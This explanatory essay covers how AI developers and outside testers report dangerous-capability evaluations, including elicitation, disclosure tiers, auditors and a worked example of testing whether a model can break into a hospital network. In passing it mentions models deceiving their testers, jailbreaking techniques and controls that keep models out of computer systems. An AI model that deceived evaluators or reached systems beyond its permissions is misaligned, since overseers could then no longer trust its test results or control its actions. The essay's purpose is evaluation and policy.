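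These principles are SecureBio's own commitments, and it helped write the standard it says it meets. Readers can check its claims to some extent against its published reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Funding is a wider problem for independent testing. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes charitable support for this work as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. Testers paid from such a fund would still depend on the industry, but not on any single company.

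Government testers face a different kind of pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISSI, the US government's testing centre, were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A reader who distrusts both the companies and the government may find two testers with opposed interests more persuasive than one neutral tester, since each of the two has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

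### What developers have agreed to

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable models, who can show that they comply by following its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter commit to minimising the risk of under-elicitation and of a model deceiving its testers, and to matching the elicitation that people misusing the model could realistically achieve. According to the International Network's guidance, evaluations under the Code must have internal validity (the result does not come from a fault in the test), external validity (it carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (other people can obtain it again).

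These regulatory provisions cover the main disputes about elicitation but don't resolve them. They set no minimum number of attempts and no token budget. A company and a regulator could still disagree about what a criminal gang can realistically achieve, just as a company and a sceptic can.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised the White House in December 2026 to hire outside auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each is to hire one "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so they concern what models do more than how thoroughly anyone tests their abilities.

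Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the labs' pledges to hire auditors are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. Whether the audits make null results more credible will depend on terms the announcement does not settle, above all whether auditors can test model versions without safeguards and publish what they find.

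### Details that could help an attacker

A full account of how testers got a model to attack a hospital network is also a set of instructions for doing it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of disclosure for tests in biology.

| Who sees it | What they see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, example tasks, main findings and limitations |
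| Trusted researchers, governments and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and elicitation techniques such as scaffolds and fine-tuning |
| The developer and others responsible for dealing with the risk | Specific weaknesses in the model, training data and private datasets |

Elicitation techniques are in the middle row, so the public would not see the details that matter most to a dispute about a null result. Many of the Forum's experts wanted to publish the techniques, but there was not enough consensus. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers might publish general principles, such as the use of tools, or the number of hours they spent on elicitation.

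Some experts argue that developers should disclose more about their testing when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, the methods failed to produce anything dangerous, so publishing them should do less harm than publishing methods that worked. This argument is good but not conclusive, because a scaffold that failed with one model may succeed with the next, and a list of failed approaches saves an attacker from repeating them. Developers could publish the failed methods for a model that only they can run, and be more careful about a scaffold that anyone could attach to another company's model.

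### Thorough tests and thorough paperwork

Writing a fuller report takes little work compared with running the tests behind it. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for every item and found that a few sentences were often enough. Elicitation takes far more time and money. Long runs, several scaffolds, fine-tuning and dozens of planted abilities could easily take longer than the gap between two releases. The Canadian guidance suggests that disclosure should be in proportion to a system's risk, and the same principle makes sense for testing. A developer could reserve the full set of controls for models that come close to a threshold on cheaper tests.

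Small outside testers have to be even more selective, and the International Network treats their priorities as an open question. According to AISI, the institutes have not settled what testers should share or how flexible a report template should be. The Canadian guidance warns that overly rigid formats may encourage gaming.

A developer can meet a checklist without learning much about its model. STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it fully. McCaslin and colleagues tried to discourage empty answers by asking for specifics, such as the experience of the people who wrote the questions. But one of their sample answers describes 47 jailbreaking techniques (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) without saying how often any of them worked. A reader would learn more from the share of refusals that the testers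 overcame, since one good technique may be more useful than 47 weak ones.

An overall score has a similar weakness. Each STREAM item is worth one point, so a report could score 27 out of 28 while omitting the account of elicitation on which its conclusion depends. Readers should check whether a report addresses their own objection before looking at the total.

### Readers without clearance

When the details are too dangerous to publish and the sceptic is not in any trusted network, McCaslin and colleagues recommend an attestation. The developer shows the details to an independent party, such as a government institute, which publicly states what it found. How much this should persuade anyone depends on how often that party would refuse to endorse poor work.

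After a hundred failures, the sceptic who sees a 30% chance that the elicitation on the hospital network was adequate goes from 50% to 41% sure that the model can break in. Suppose an institute then attests that the elicitation was adequate, and that it would do so 95% of the time if this were true. If it would also endorse inadequate elicitation half the time, the sceptic's 30% should rise only to about 45%, and the sceptic should end up 36% sure that the model can break in. If it would endorse inadequate elicitation only 5% of the time, the 30% should rise to about 89%, and the sceptic should end up about 10% sure.

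An institute's endorsement gives a sceptic little reason to change their mind if the institute has never publicly refused one. It could build a record by publishing how many developers it has turned down, or by letting someone test whether it catches deliberately flawed evaluations.

Developers have other options that reveal nothing dangerous. They can publish their whole method on a harmless task of similar difficulty, such as a puzzle network that resembles no real system, and let anyone try to get a better score from the same model. They can let critics nominate an expert they trust who has clearance. They can also release withheld details once the danger has passed. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that weaknesses in a model could be shared more widely after a fix, or after a set period such as 12 months. These options won't satisfy critics who insist on seeing everything now, but publishing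 everything now would also give it to criminals.

### One sentence, rewritten

A developer might summarise its hospital test by writing "No significant capability was found." That sentence doesn't name the ability, model, user or budget, so readers can't check it. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes an evaluation result as the performance of a specified system under a specified procedure. The following version applies that idea, using an invented company, test and numbers.

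> We tested whether our model could break into a small hospital's network for someone with $20,000 and no hacking skill. We used the version we released on 3 March, which was further trained not to refuse. An outside firm built 20 new simulated networks of five machines each, with working alarms. The model had standard hacking tools and our best scaffold. It made five attempts on each network, using up to 100 million tokens and costing about $200 per attempt, and never fetched the target file. The true success rate could be as high as 3% if the attempts were independent, or 14% if all five attempts on a network succeed or fail together. A stronger model fetched the file on 14 of the 20 networks with the same scaffold. Our testers also recovered 9 of 10 abilities that an outside critic had hidden in other models. Before the final test we tried 14 prompts and three scaffolds on other networks,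 also without success. The critic chose 50 transcripts at random and found two runs in which a tool had crashed. On average the model entered 1.2 machines with 1 million tokens, 1.9 with 10 million and 2.6 with 100 million. Progress had not levelled off, so someone with a much larger budget might succeed. We put the chance that our elicitation was adequate for this user at 80%. If a capable model would succeed in 5% of attempts, a reader who was 50% sure that the model could do this should now be about 17% sure. One of our reviewers put the chance of adequate elicitation at 60%, which would leave that reader 29% sure. We told the critic before the test that two successes would lead us to delay the release. We did not fine-tune the model on hacking tasks or test attacks that involve tricking hospital staff. Our conclusion does not apply to government hackers or to anyone who has stolen the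 weights. It expires on 3 September, or earlier if someone publishes a scaffold that clearly improves scores on similar networks.
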